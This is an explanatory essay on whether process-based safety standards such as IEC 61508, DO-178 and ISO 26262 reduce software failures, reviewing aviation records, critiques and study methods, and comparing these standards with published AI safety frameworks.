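# Do process-based safety standards reduce failures, and what does the answer mean for AI safety frameworks?

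## What process standards and AI safety frameworks require

A process standard mostly requires developers to carry out certain activities and produce certain documents, rather than to show that the finished product has certain measured properties. In aviation, rail, car manufacture and process control, regulators and customers accept safety-critical software partly because its developers followed such a standard. IEC 61508 is the general standard for electronic safety systems, DO-178 covers software in aircraft, and ISO 26262 covers road vehicles. Since 2023, several companies that build the most capable AI models have published similar policies, called AI safety frameworks. All of these documents rest on the claim that an organisation that carries out the listed steps will build something that fails less often, or does less harm, than it otherwise would have. Engineers have argued about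 that claim for decades.

### Why software is hard to certify

Mechanical and electrical parts wear out, which helps engineers predict their failures. An engineer can run a few hundred identical relays until they break, count the failures per hour and use the result to estimate how long the next relay will last. Software does not wear out. It fails when conditions expose a mistake in its specification, design or code. Engineers call such a mistake a systematic fault. Whenever those conditions recur, every copy of the program will fail in the same way, so a spare copy does not provide the protection that a spare relay does when the main one burns out.

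Testing covers only a small part of what a program can do. A function that reads two 32-bit numbers has about 1.8 × 10¹⁹ possible inputs, and testing them all at a million per second would take more than 580,000 years. Most programs also store values from earlier inputs, so the order of inputs matters. The International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC, 2004) says in a basic guide to its own standard that these systems are usually too complex for anyone to determine every way they can fail or to test everything they can do, "although testing is still essential".

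One could instead run the finished system under realistic conditions and count its dangerous failures. Martyn Thomas, a software engineer and critic of the standards, accepted that this works in principle for any failure rate and any cause, but said that hardly anyone attempts it (Thomas 2003, in *Issues in Safety Assurance*). One obvious obstacle is the waiting time, since a rate of one dangerous failure per million hours means one in 114 years of continuous running. Engineers also can't easily calculate the rate by estimating each cause of failure separately. Thomas examined seven causes and found usable data for two, component breakdown and accidental human error. The other five included bad specifications and design mistakes.

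If nobody can measure the safety of the software directly, process standards at least let a regulator check the work that produced it.

### From a hazard to a certificate

IEC's guide explains the method using a hypothetical machine with a rotating blade under a hinged cover. The operator lifts the cover to clean the blade, and lifting it must cut the motor's power and apply a brake before a hand can reach the blade. This is an example of functional safety, the part of a system's safety that depends on its control and protection functions working correctly. The guide uses an overheating motor to show what the term excludes. A sensor that switches the motor off provides functional safety, but insulation that withstands the heat does not, even though both protect against the same hazard.

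The work starts with a hazard analysis, which determines what the braking function has to do. In IEC's example, lifting the cover by more than 5 millimetres must trigger the brake, and the blade must then stop within one second. A risk assessment then determines how dependable the function has to be, based on the injury (a bruise or an amputated hand) and how often the operator lifts the cover, which could be many times a day or less than once a month. IEC gives this function a safety integrity level (SIL) of 2, on a scale where 4 is the most demanding. The level applies to everything the function needs: the switch on the cover, the circuit, the motor and the brake.

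IEC's example ends there, but suppose the manufacturer puts a small programmable controller between the switch and the brake. A plain circuit of switches and relays could be exempt from some of the standard's requirements, because engineers can work out completely how it behaves when a part breaks. They cannot do that for the controller, so the software requirements apply in full. The team documents each step of the work. It writes a safety plan and a specification of what the software must do, designs the program, codes it under a set of programming rules, reviews the output of each step, and tests the modules separately and then together. Finally, it tests a finished machine by lifting the cover and timing how long the blade takes to stop. The team must also plan for maintenance, and if it later changes the program, it must work out which earlier steps the change has invalidated.

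The SIL determines how much of this the team does and which methods it uses. Tables in IEC 61508 grade techniques as "recommended" or "highly recommended" for each level, and stronger techniques get higher grades as the SIL rises. They include static analysis, in which a tool examines the code without running it, and formal proof, in which engineers show mathematically that a program meets its specification.

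An assessor then examines the records. IEC's *Functional safety of electrical/electronic/programmable electronic safety-related systems* (2025), the voting draft of a third edition, sets minimum levels of independence for the people who verify, validate, audit and assess the work. Independent bodies such as the TÜVs, which are German inspection companies, issue certificates; IEC does not. *Understanding IEC 61508* (2025), an introduction to the standard by the consultancy Gofore, names the TÜVs as frequent assessors of components. If the assessor finds the plan, the reviews and the test records in order, the controller receives a certificate of conformity. The SIL of the braking function also depends on the switch, the brake and how the manufacturer has connected them, so the controller's certificate is not enough to establish it.

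### IEC 61508 and its integrity levels

The integrity level is older than IEC 61508. *SILs and Software* (Bishop, 2005) traces it to guidelines on programmable systems from the Health and Safety Executive (HSE), Britain's workplace safety regulator. The HSE expected such systems to contain design faults, and people at the time thought those faults could not be treated probabilistically, so a "level of safety integrity" was used instead. From early on, the level described how well the safety function had to behave and also labelled a suitable set of development methods. IEC 61508 kept both uses and added a numerical range of dangerous failures for each level.

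There are two scales because some safety functions are needed more often than others. HSE puts the dividing line at once a year. An emergency shutdown system in a chemical plant may go unused for years, so the measure is the probability of failure on demand, which is the chance that the function fails when needed. For a function in frequent or constant use, the measure is dangerous failures per hour. The ranges below are those Thomas reproduces from the standard, and the last column converts the hourly rates into years of continuous running.

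| SIL | Low demand: average probability of failure on demand | High demand or continuous: dangerous failures per hour | Average time between dangerous failures at the hourly rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 10⁻⁵ to 10⁻⁴ | 10⁻⁹ to 10⁻⁸ | 11,400 to 114,000 years |
| 3 | 10⁻⁴ to 10⁻³ | 10⁻⁸ to 10⁻⁷ | 1,140 to 11,400 years |
| 2 | 10⁻³ to 10⁻² | 10⁻⁷ to 10⁻⁶ | 114 to 1,140 years |
| 1 | 10⁻² to 10⁻¹ | 10⁻⁶ to 10⁻⁵ | 11 to 114 years |

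If an operator cleans the blade every week, the braking function is rated on the hourly scale. At SIL 2, a thousand such machines running continuously should have a total of about one to nine dangerous failures of the function a year. Lundteigen and Rausand note in *Concepts and Requirements* that critical railway signalling functions often have to meet SIL 4, the highest level. The IEC sets no failure target below 10⁻⁵ per demand or 10⁻⁹ per hour for any single system, because it considers these figures the limit of what relatively complex systems can currently achieve.

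Engineers can use component failure data to calculate whether a design falls inside its target range for random hardware failures. They have no such calculation for mistakes in the software. The IEC draft states that the probability of systematic failures "cannot in general be quantified", and that its requirements for avoiding them come from industrial experience and judgement. It still allows the developer of a safety function to claim the target figure if they have met all the requirements. Nobody has measured whether the software achieves that figure, and engineers dispute whether the required methods can support the claim.

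### DO-178 and ISO 26262

Aviation reached a similar arrangement with fewer numbers. DO-178 is the work of RTCA, an American non-profit organisation that writes aviation standards, and of its European counterpart EUROCAE, which publishes the same text as ED-12. It has five software levels, and the level depends on the worst thing that a failure of the software could do to the aircraft:

- Level A: the failure would prevent continued safe flight and landing.
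- Level B: it would greatly reduce safety margins, overload the crew, or seriously injure or kill a small number of people on board.
- Level C: it would significantly reduce safety margins or add significantly to the crew's work.
- Level D: it would cause slight inconvenience or a slight increase in workload.
- Level E: it would have no effect on safety.

In DO-178, these levels differ in which objectives the developer must meet and how independent the checking must be. The standard attaches no failure rate to any of them.

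At level A, the developer writes plans for certification, development, verification, configuration management (keeping track of which version of everything is current) and quality assurance, along with house rules for requirements, design and code. Each requirement must trace down to the code that implements it and the test that checks it. Developers also trace upwards, because a low-level requirement with no parent may have introduced a function that nobody intended. Someone has to assess any such requirement for safety. Nobody may review their own work. While the tests run, a tool records which parts of the code they exercise, and any part they miss points to a missing test, a missing requirement or code that should not be there. The compiler, which turns source code into machine instructions, may add instructions that correspond to nothing in the source, and the developer must verify those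 separately.

DO-178 still gives developers considerable flexibility. It does not fix the order of the work, and developers may reconstruct missing documents from existing code. Conformance is also optional. The US Federal Aviation Administration's (FAA) *Airborne Software Development Assurance Using EUROCAE ED-12( ) and RTCA DO-178( )* (2017) describes the standard as one acceptable way, but not the only way, to satisfy the airworthiness rules. A developer who chooses it, however, must follow it in all applicable respects. The FAA has too few engineers to oversee every project, so it delegates much of the oversight to specially qualified engineers in the industry.

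ISO 26262 applies the same general approach to road vehicles, with its own four levels, ASIL A to D. Gofore wrote in November 2025 that the standard's edition dates from 2018.

IEC 61508 is under revision, and its third edition is close to publication. The second edition (IEC, 2010), which replaced the 1998 edition, is still in force in December 2026. The catalogue record for Part 1 of the new edition, IEC's *Functional safety of electrical/electronic/programmable electronic safety-related systems* (2026), shows that voting closed on 13 November 2026 with the text still in development. The 61508 Association, a British trade group, expects publication in early 2027 (*Standards Development*). The new edition will set more detailed requirements for staff competence and the independence of checkers, and its scope addresses artificial intelligence for the first time. The 2025 draft sorts AI software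 into classes. It covers class I without extra requirements, covers class II only in combination with extra requirements from a separate specification, and makes no such provision for class III.

According to AdaCore's *What is DO-178B?*, the current aviation software standard, DO-178C, was issued in December 2011 to replace DO-178B, which dated from December 1992. The list of work in progress that the FAA (2026) reported in June does not include a DO-178D, but it does include a supplement on commercial off-the-shelf and open-source software and a new FAA circular to go with it. Much of the evidence on these standards concerns software written under DO-178B, so the change to DO-178C matters less for that evidence than it might seem.

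### What a certificate establishes

Conformance means doing what a standard requires, and efficacy is the reduction in failures that conformance causes. The assessor of the blade controller has checked conformance by confirming that the plan exists, a second engineer signed the reviews, and the tests ran and passed. Assessing efficacy would mean comparing this controller with the one the same company would have built without the standard, and the assessor's file has no information about that second controller.

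Patrick Graydon and Michael Holloway, two NASA researchers who organised a workshop on this problem in 2014, point out in *Planning the Unplanned Experiment* that one can assess a standard as written or as applied. The text is the same for everyone, but assessors interpret it differently, and developers can satisfy it with different combinations of reviews, analyses and tests, which Graydon and Holloway call recipes. If some recipes prevent more failures than others, there is no single answer to whether DO-178C works, and how well each recipe works may be as interesting as how well the standard does.

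It also matters which failures one counts. A defect is a flaw in the software or its specification, even if it has never caused trouble. An incident is an event in operation that caused harm or could have done so. Bishop gives figures from a real SIL 1 project that show how much the two can differ. Developers found 800 faults in a 200,000-line program and judged 25 of them dangerous. In 3,000 hours of operation after release, seven more faults came to light, none of them dangerous. A method that removed half of the 800 faults would look very good in a count of defects, but it might do nothing for safety if the 25 dangerous faults were all in the other half.

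Correctness is also different from safety. Software is correct if it meets its specification. Suppose the blade's specification allows one second for stopping, and a practised operator can get a hand under the cover in half a second. A correct program will brake as specified, and the operator will still lose a finger. DO-178C is mostly about correctness. Its requirements come from a separate safety analysis of the aircraft, and its purpose is to show that the software meets them. Graydon and Holloway note that it doesn't give the safety-related requirements any special treatment. ISO 26262 goes further and includes a process for assessing hazards, but only those caused by the failure of individual electronic items. It governs how a manufacturer builds an electronic stability control system, which helps a driver to avoid skidding, if the manufacturer decides to fit one. The decision whether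 to fit it might well matter more to safety, but the standard doesn't cover that decision.

Some standards ask for a safety case, which is a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a given system is acceptably safe for a specific use. For the blade, the top claim might be that cleaning the machine exposes nobody to an unacceptable risk of injury. Narrower claims would support it (the brake stops the blade in time, the controller detects a broken switch), each backed by test results or analysis. A reader can challenge any step, for instance by asking how anyone knows that one second is fast enough. Under DO-178C, the developer submits a summary of what the project did to meet the objectives, and the argument that those activities make the aircraft safe stays implicit. A safety case can have a similar weakness. If its evidence that the software will not fail dangerously is that the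 team used the methods for SIL 2, the case is only as strong as the link between those methods and dangerous failures.

### AI safety frameworks

An AI safety framework is a developer's published policy for assessing and limiting severe risks from its most capable AI models. Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy and OpenAI's Preparedness Framework are examples. They differ in detail and have changed over time, but their general design has five parts.

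The developer begins with risk identification, listing the severe harms that its models might cause or make easier, typically including help with biological weapons and large cyberattacks. For each risk it sets one or more capability thresholds, which are levels of dangerous ability at which the framework requires stronger safeguards. A hypothetical threshold is "the model can guide a person with basic laboratory training through making a dangerous pathogen". Evaluations test whether a model has reached a threshold. They may use expert-level questions, long tasks that the model carries out with software tools, or trials that compare people who have the model's help with people who do not. A positive result triggers safeguards, such as filtering the model's answers, monitoring its users, protecting the model against theft, or delaying its release. Governance covers who signs the decision,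 who may object, what the company publishes and how it can amend the policy.

AI safety frameworks follow much the same order as process standards. Risk identification corresponds to hazard analysis. Thresholds sort models into grades, with heavier obligations for higher grades, much as safety integrity levels sort safety functions and software levels sort aircraft software. Safeguards correspond to the recommended techniques, and governance covers planning, record-keeping and assessment.

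The comparison is inexact in some respects. A SIL specifies how dependable a protective function must be, whereas a capability threshold concerns how dangerous the model itself could be and includes no range of tolerable failures. IEC committees write the standard for others to apply, and IEC leaves certification to independent bodies. An AI developer writes its own framework, applies it to its own models and decides whether a threshold has been crossed, unless the framework or a law assigns that decision to someone else. Frameworks also differ from a standard that only prescribes activities, because evaluations measure the product.

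The evaluations, however, measure what a model can do under test. Drawing conclusions about risk from them requires assuming that the tests would reveal the dangerous ability if the model had it, that the threshold sits below the point where serious harm becomes likely, and that the safeguards stop enough of the misuse or malfunction that would otherwise follow. A framework prescribes steps on the assumption that they lower risk, much as IEC 61508 prescribes methods for SIL 2 and allows the developer to claim the SIL 2 failure rate. An auditor with access to the company's records could establish conformance, meaning that the company ran every evaluation on schedule and installed every safeguard on its list, but this would not show that the steps lowered risk.

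## The case that the standards work

Defenders of process standards usually start with aircraft. Dewi Daniels, a British specialist in avionics software, set out the basic argument in *The Efficacy of DO-178B* (2014), 22 years after RTCA issued the standard. He wrote that more than 22,000 certified jets were in service and that nobody had ascribed a hull loss in passenger service to software failure. (A hull loss is an accident that destroys an aircraft or damages it beyond economic repair.) Daniels called this "a comforting and surprising result", surprising because he did not think the software was free of defects, even at level A.

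### The record up to 2026

The fleet has grown since then. Boeing's *Statistical Summary of Commercial Jet Airplane Accidents* (2026) counts 30,660 jets, which flew 78.3 million hours in 2025. At that volume, even one software-caused crash per 100 million flight hours would mean about four crashes every five years, enough to notice. The rate of fatal accidents from all causes fell by 60% between the decade ending in 2015 and the decade ending in 2025. Boeing lists six hull losses for 2025: a cabin fire, a collision with an army helicopter, a landing that ended upside down, a runway excursion, an engine that came off the wing and a failed landing gear. None of its short descriptions mentions software.

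The claim has become narrower. Two Boeing 737 MAX aircraft crashed in 2018 and 2019, killing 346 people (Daniels 2020, *The Boeing 737 MAX Accidents*). In both crashes, the software carried out unsafe behaviour that engineers had specified. By July 2020 Daniels claimed only that no hull loss in passenger service had come from "the software implementing the requirements incorrectly". Peter Ladkin of Bielefeld University quotes this wording in a reply on a mailing list for safety engineers (Ladkin 2020, in *Correctness by Construction*).

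Boeing leaves the June 2025 crash of an Air India 787 out of its statistics because the cause is undetermined. The plane lost engine thrust just after take-off, and 260 people died. By late July 2026, investigators had found no defect in the locking mechanism of the fuel switches and were still examining a thrust control module, according to IANS's *No defect found in fuel control switch of Air India plane* (2026). The final report was still pending, according to Xinhua's *Indian gov't says no defects found in fuel switch* (2026).

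Defenders can also point out that the jets that depend most on software are the safest. Airbus' *A Statistical Analysis of Commercial Aviation Accidents* (2026) compares ten-year average fatal accident rates across generations of aircraft. The third generation, which introduced electronic cockpit displays and flight management computers, has 0.14 fatal accidents per million flights. The fourth, in which computers carry the pilot's commands to the control surfaces and block manoeuvres that would exceed safe limits, has 0.04. John Rushby, a computer scientist at SRI International, gives another example in *New Challenges In Certification For Aircraft Software* (2011). Accidents in which disoriented pilots flew sound aircraft into the ground used to account for half of all aviation deaths, but warning systems that only software makes possible have largely ended them.

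These figures mostly show how useful the software's functions are. Both generations fly with software developed under some version of DO-178, so the difference between them doesn't measure the standard's effect. Airbus, whose own aircraft make most of the fourth-generation flights, also credits regulation, safety culture and training. Still, defenders can fairly conclude that faults in the software have not cancelled out the safety it added.

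### How a standard could prevent failures

Rushby judged that the DO-178B approach "does seem to be effective". He thought this was probably because its requirements are sound and based on experience, and because developers follow them diligently under conscientious monitoring. He added that safety culture, experience and conservatism from outside the standard may also have contributed. Graydon and Holloway, drawing on their 2014 workshop, describe several ways a standard might produce such an effect.

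One argument for process-based standards is that they act as a series of filters. *Analysis of Critical Systems Certification* (Steele and Knight, 2014) treats certification as a safety-critical system whose "accident" is approving something the certifier should have rejected. Each required activity filters out some faults. A review might catch an ambiguous requirement, a test might catch a wrong calculation, and a coverage measurement might catch code that no requirement calls for.

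A series of filters catches more faults when the filters miss different ones. Suppose a program starts with 1,000 faults and goes through three checks, each of which catches 80% of the faults that reach it. Eight faults survive. But if all three checks miss the same 200 faults, the second and third add nothing. Daniels knew of no public evidence on how well any single DO-178B objective works, and without it nobody can say which case is closer to the truth. The filter model doesn't assume that certification works well. Steele (2013) developed it in *Systematic Analysis of Critical Systems Certification* to find and repair weaknesses in certification, and argued that existing standards have faults that can lead regulators to approve unsafe systems.

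Developers may also learn from a standard. A developer who reads that every requirement needs a test has to learn to write testable requirements, and may keep doing so on later projects. Graydon and Holloway note that this could improve systems even if nobody assessed conformance.

The standard may also prevent failures by keeping incompetent firms out. DO-178B has 66 objectives for level A software and 28 for level D, and a company without the skills to meet them may give up or never get approval. Several people at the workshop thought the best teams would still build acceptably safe software without the standards. If they were right, a standard could prevent many failures without changing how good firms work, and a researcher who compared those firms' certified and uncertified projects would find no effect.

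Finally, certification gives assessors leverage, because a developer who needs approval has a strong reason to listen when an assessor objects to a design. The assessor can then hold out for a safer one. On this account, the exact wording of the standard matters less than the judgement of the person applying it. In the United States, the FAA often delegates this oversight to engineers who work for the company being assessed. Rushby accepts that this looks like a conflict of interest, but the argument for delegation is that insiders know their systems better than outside reviewers would. These engineers are also involved throughout development, with formal reviews at set stages, so they can object while a design is still fairly easy to change.

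Some evidence suggests that these reviews are more than a formality. *Safety certification of airborne software* (Dodd and Habli, 2012) describes audit results as unpredictable and uses data from 58 software releases across nine aerospace projects to build a statistical method for predicting them. Unpredictable results imply that a developer can fail an audit, but they could also mean that different auditors would reach different verdicts on the same software, which would make the leverage less useful.

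Rushby thought that aviation suited this kind of standard unusually well. Passenger aircraft are fundamentally similar, so one standard can cover them all, and big innovations arrive 10 to 20 years apart, so a slow committee can keep it up to date. Investigators examine every accident and incident, and their findings inform later standards. Relatively few companies develop aircraft systems, most of them have long experience, and Boeing and Airbus have traditionally worked closely with their suppliers. Medical devices, by contrast, vary so much that one standard might fit them badly. Even within aviation, Rushby worried that companies were outsourcing software to places with no tradition of safety culture, and that manufacturers were watching their subcontractors less closely than before. If good software had depended heavily on that culture and oversight, the same standard would produce worse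 software without them.

### The warning against cutting

Conforming to DO-178B is expensive, and people who want to reduce the cost argue that some of its objectives are unnecessary. Daniels replied that nobody knows why the standard works, so anyone who removes an objective might remove one that prevents accidents.

Rushby gives an example of how this could happen. Tests at level A must satisfy a criterion called modified condition/decision coverage, which requires them to exercise the branches in the code very thoroughly. The obvious purpose is thorough testing, but the rule may serve two others. Testers have to derive the tests from the requirements while a tool measures coverage on the code, so they can reach full coverage only if the requirements are almost as detailed as the code. The same procedure also reveals code that no requirement calls for. A company that bought a tool to generate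 tests directly from the code could reach the same coverage figure for less money and lose both of the other benefits without noticing.

This is sensible advice for anyone revising DO-178C, but it is weak evidence that the standard works, because the same argument would justify keeping a useless objective. To find out which objectives matter, Daniels proposed that one team verify an existing open-source program to level D while a second team verified it to level C and then did the extra work for levels B and A. Researchers would compare the defects found with the effort spent.

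### Other explanations for the record

Some defenders make a stronger causal claim than Daniels or Rushby do. The safety engineer Nancy Leveson, for example, wrote in 2012 that standards-based approaches had "lowered accident rates dramatically" in industries such as aviation. Graydon and Holloway quote her but find this argument from history unconvincing for two reasons.

The first is that a third factor might explain both the conformance and the safety. Careful developers may both follow standards closely and build safe software, and their software might be just as safe without the standards. Martyn Thomas, replying to Daniels on the same mailing list, named some candidates specific to aviation (Thomas 2018, in *A small taste of what we're up against*). Manufacturers have "an existential stake in avoiding hull losses", investigators examine every hull loss closely, and designers invest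 heavily in making aircraft survive the failure of any single system. The last especially undermines the argument from the record, because if the rest of the aircraft is built to tolerate a software failure, the absence of crashes is weaker evidence that the software rarely fails.

Graydon and Holloway also object that nobody has measured the correlation between conformance and safety. Almost all airliner software follows DO-178 or an agreed equivalent, so there is hardly anything to compare it with. In many applications, the relevant accidents are also too rare to count reliably. The standard has also gone through several versions, and stories about lenient assessors suggest that conformance has not always meant the same thing.

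Pilots also deserve some credit for the record. Ladkin accepted Daniels's narrower claim of 2020 but answered that there "could well have been three" such hull losses: a Malaysian Boeing 777 near Perth in 2005 and two Qantas Airbus A330s in 2008. He said luck and piloting skill had saved the three aircraft. Daniels had raised a similar worry in 2014. The pilot of the 777 was able to disconnect the autopilot and land normally, which suggested to Daniels that aviation had been relying on automation less than people supposed.

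Defenders can partly answer these near misses. Daniels (2018) pointed out in *A small taste of what we're up against* that the software involved in the 777 incident and the first A330 incident dated from DO-178A, the version before DO-178B. Those incidents may therefore not count against DO-178B. By the same reasoning, though, the many hours aircraft have flown safely with DO-178A software can't count in DO-178B's favour.

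In *How did systems get so safe without adequate analysis methods?*, McDermid and Rae (2014) ask why fatal accident rates have fallen for decades across many industries even though engineers still analyse hazards with techniques designed for much simpler systems, and often apply them badly. They say the same concerns extend to safety standards. Standards may still help, but a good safety record is much weaker evidence for any particular method, because safety has also improved where the methods were poor.

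### How much credit the standard could deserve

Rushby tried to put rough numbers on this. The regulations tolerate different failure rates for different hazards, with about one in a billion per flight hour for the worst. DO-178B, however, is about correctness, and it simply demands more evidence of correctness at higher levels. To connect the two, Rushby used an idea from earlier work by Bertolino and Strigini and by Littlewood: the probability that a program is "perfect", meaning that it will never cause a safety failure however long it runs. A perfect program never fails, so the chance of failure is at most

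P(failure) ≤ P(imperfect) × P(failure, given imperfect).

Regulators in different industries focus on different terms of this product. Nuclear regulators assume that the software is imperfect, which sets the first term to 1, and ask for extensive random testing to show that the chance of imperfect software failing is below about one in a thousand. Aircraft certification in effect assumes that imperfect software will fail, which sets the second term to 1, and relies on the development process to make the chance of imperfection tiny. On that assumption, if the absence of crashes showed that level A software fails less than once in a billion hours, DO-178B would have to make the chance of imperfection about one in a billion too.

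Rushby did not believe that, because software had contributed to several incidents and one accident with serious injuries, and the programs involved had flown far fewer than a billion hours. He therefore put the overall failure rate of recent software at perhaps one in ten million per hour, or worse. He also noted that manufacturers test complete aircraft and systems on a massive scale, and that developers take no credit for this testing under DO-178B. If that testing alone brings the second term below one in a thousand, the first term need only be about one in ten thousand to account for the rate he estimated. The calculation is a sketch, as Rushby says, and ignores the difference between failures per hour and failures per demand. But it shows how the record could be excellent even if the standard contributed much less to it.

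Daniels would probably object to the whole calculation. *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics* (Daniels and Tudor, 2022) argues that a program's past running is often a poor guide to how it will behave. For example, a program that mishandles 29 February, if started on 1 March 2016, would run for 35,040 hours without a failure and then fail on 29 February 2020.

That is a fair point about a single program, but it is hard to reconcile with citing the safe record of 22,000 jets as evidence. The record may be better evidence about a development process, which produced many different programs, than about how any one program will perform in the future. Even then, it mainly covers the kinds of aircraft and software that companies built in the past.

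### The pattern of faults

Daniels's best reply to the third-factor objection is his 2018 claim that most incidents involving avionics software came from its requirements. The program did what its specification said, but the specification turned out to be unsafe in some unforeseen situation. In ordinary software, coding errors cause a much higher proportion of incidents. His examples were the memory errors that attackers exploited in Internet Explorer and a stray line in Apple's code that made it skip a security check. DO-178B concentrates on making code match its requirements, so if it worked, we would expect few coding errors. Skilled pilots and backup systems don't explain the pattern so easily, because they should help an aircraft survive both kinds of fault.

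This is better evidence than the number of crashes, since it ties the result to what the standard makes developers do. It still doesn't rule out careful developers as the common cause. Coding errors are probably easier to find than a situation that nobody thought of, so a careful team might produce the same pattern without any standard. The data are also thin. Daniels had listed 15 incidents in an earlier paper, mostly from Ladkin's public collection, and both men suspected that others had not been made public. If the reply is right, it supports a smaller claim than the safety record seemed to, namely that DO-178B helps keep coding errors out of aircraft but protects much less against errors in the requirements.

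## The case that the standards have never been properly tested

Fifteen incidents are not much evidence for judging a standard, and most other evidence on process standards comes from records kept for other purposes. Some researchers therefore take a third position, that nobody knows whether the standards work. Graydon and Holloway describe relying on an untested standard as an experiment. Regulators accept software because it conforms, airlines and factories run it, and people find out later whether it was safe. Unless someone decides in advance what data to collect, the experiment will probably not produce a clear answer.

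### Early reviews of the standards

Researchers had been making similar complaints for 20 years. A £690,000 British project, with British Rail among its partners, tried to measure what software standards achieve. It ran from 1990 to 1995 and reviewed 250 standards, according to the Centre for Software Reliability's *SMARTIE* page. Pfleeger, Fenton and Page (1994) reported on the project in *Evaluating Software Engineering Standards*. They asked why projects still produced disappointing software despite so many standards, and suggested that the standards had codified methods that nobody had rigorously shown to be effective. They also studied the reliability and maintainability of almost two million lines of industrial code, and advised that small changes to standards, especially those on data collection, would give companies much better information about their own projects.

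Formal methods, in which engineers specify and check software mathematically, show how a technique can become compulsory without good evidence. Fenton, Pfleeger and Glass (1994), in *Science and Substance*, note that Britain's interim defence standard for safety-critical software, Def Stan 00-55, required formal methods. The best-known evidence in their favour came from IBM, which had spent 12 years using a formal notation called Z to respecify parts of a large commercial system. Participants reported 60% fewer failures and savings of almost $5.5 million, but the published results did not include the data behind those claims. In an experiment by the computer scientist Peter Naur, formal notation often led to more defects. Fenton and colleagues considered the value of formal methods unproven, and wanted projects to use them in experiments that others could learn from. They thought the evidence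 for code inspection was much better, because several studies had found it the cheapest and most effective way to find faults.

Four years later, Fenton and Neil (1998), in *A Strategy for Improving Safety Related Software Engineering Standards*, reported no evidence that any existing software standard was effective, meaning that its proper use improved the product at a reasonable cost. They were more worried that most standards were written so that nobody could ever find out. They compared Def Stan 00-55 with the British safety standard for pushchairs, which has 28 requirements, all about the pushchair itself and all objectively checkable. Def Stan 00-55 has 115 requirements, of which 88 concern the development process, 13 concern resources such as staff and tools, and 14 concern internal properties of the documents and code. None concerns how the finished software behaves in use. A draft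 of IEC 61508 required source code to be "readable, understandable, and testable", which leaves each assessor to decide what that means.

Comparing software with pushchairs is a little unfair, because pushchairs are similar to one another and engineers know what makes them dangerous. Fenton and Neil accept that software is too varied and changes too quickly for committees to write similar product tests for it. That explains why software standards prescribe activities instead, but it isn't evidence that the activities work.

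### The National Academies report

*Software for Dependable Systems* (2007), a report by the US National Academies' National Research Council, said evidence that existing certification schemes work was "hard to come by". It noted that people in aviation held their certification process in high regard, but it called software security certification a "dismal failure".

The evidence on security came from the Common Criteria, an international scheme in which accredited laboratories evaluate products at one of seven levels. Windows 2000 passed at level 4, the highest level that vendors usually seek for commercial products. The evaluation cost many millions of dollars and continued for about three years after Microsoft had released the product. While developing a later version, Windows Server 2003, Microsoft analysed how attackers might get in and ran tools that search code for errors. Before anyone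 had evaluated it, that version had about half the rate of critical vulnerabilities of Windows 2000. The committee also cited a comparison in which a database product with several evaluations had more vulnerabilities than one with none.

Two comparisons can't settle the matter. A committee member had taken part in the Microsoft work, and the number of known vulnerabilities depends partly on how hard people look for them. An evaluation that ends three years after release also has little chance to influence the code. But the committee's explanation for the results is plausible. At the levels companies could afford, evaluators concentrated on security features such as access controls, while attackers could use a coding error anywhere in the product. Microsoft attributed its improvement to fewer coding errors, which the evaluation did not examine in much detail. A company could therefore meet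 all of the scheme's requirements without fixing most of the flaws that attackers exploited.

Such comparisons are rare for several reasons. Software failures leave no cracked metal for investigators to examine, so they need the design documents, code and logs. Only the manufacturer may have these, and it may not want to be blamed. *A Direct Path to Dependable Software*, an article based on the same study, also points out that no agency had the job of recording deaths related to software. By contrast, the US government records every fatal road accident, about 40,000 a year when the article appeared, so researchers can relate deaths to car design.

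The National Research Council committee mostly declined to endorse or criticise particular development methods because it lacked the evidence to do so. It recommended instead that developers state exactly what they claim about a system and provide evidence for those claims. Regulators still face a difficult decision in the meantime. According to the committee, some people would hold back software until there is better evidence, while others would accept the risk because software also saves lives.

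### What it would mean for a standard to work

Graydon and Holloway held their workshop on 13 May 2014, alongside a European conference on dependable computing. One problem for the participants was that standards rarely specify what they are supposed to achieve. ISO 26262, for example, offers guidance to "help avoid" certain risks but doesn't specify how much it should reduce them. Graydon and Holloway set out four things people might mean when they say a standard works.

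They might mean that conformance limits how uncertain we should be about a claim, such as the claim that an aircraft's software meets the airworthiness rules. This meaning matters most to a regulator deciding whether to approve a system. It is also hard to test, and Graydon and Holloway thought too little was known to say whether any standard works in this sense.

A weaker claim is that developers who follow the standard make fewer mistakes of certain known kinds, or catch more of them. Researchers could test this more easily because they would know what to count. But the list of mistakes can go out of date. A rule against most backward jumps may once have prevented errors in assembly language, but it makes no sense for most modern languages.

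The other two meanings are promoting competence and equipping certifiers to insist on safer designs. Researchers would need to study firms that gave up on certification or never applied for it, as well as those that obtained it, to test whether a standard promotes competence. They could test whether it helps certifiers by looking at what developers changed after an assessor objected.

A standard could work in one of these senses and not in another. A standard that only kept incompetent firms out would make the public safer. But assessors use conformance to judge whether a firm's latest program is safe, and knowing that one of the remaining firms had followed every clause would give them no information about that.

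In *A formal experiment to assess the efficacy of certification standards* (2014), Wiels, a researcher at the French aerospace laboratory ONERA, considers the strictest possible meaning of efficacy, which is that one can prove mathematically that any software conforming to a standard is correct. Wiels does not claim that such a proof is possible, but considering it helps show what it would require. As Graydon and Holloway explain, the assessor's view of the program would have to cover everything the program can do, checking conformance would have to be practical, and every departure from the standard would have to correspond to an error in the program. A missing signature on a review record fails the last condition, because the program may still have no error.

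### Ways of studying a standard

The text of a standard is the easiest thing for researchers to study, because anyone who can afford a copy can search it for gaps. But researchers may learn little from the text about what developers actually do, especially when the standard covers a wide range of products. One British defence standard, for example, applies to both soldiers' personal equipment and aircraft carriers.

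A study of the standard as companies apply it would include the effects of good managers, lenient assessors and anything else that matters in practice. Researchers would need defect logs and incident reports from those companies. The companies may fear that competitors will copy them or that injured people will use the records in court.

The remaining option is to study one common set of practices that developers use to conform. The results would be useful wherever developers use the same practices. But the study could miss the effect of certification itself, because a team that expects an outside auditor may do the same reviews and tests more carefully than a team that checks its own work.

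Graydon and Holloway describe four strategies for the study itself:

| Strategy | What researchers would do | Main strength | Main weaknesses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Measure the effect | Compare accidents, incidents or defects in software built to different standards | They need not know why a standard works | Accidents are rare, and the systems may differ in other ways |
| Assess the parts | Test each required technique separately | Experiments can show cause and effect | Few experiments exist, and techniques may work differently in combination |
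| Test necessary conditions | Check something that must be true if the standard works, such as whether assessors interpret it alike | This is easier than measuring the overall effect | It can reveal a problem but cannot show that the standard works |
| Look at past problems | Check whether a known type of failure becomes rarer after a new requirement | It concentrates on problems known to matter | It can miss new problems, including any that the standard causes |

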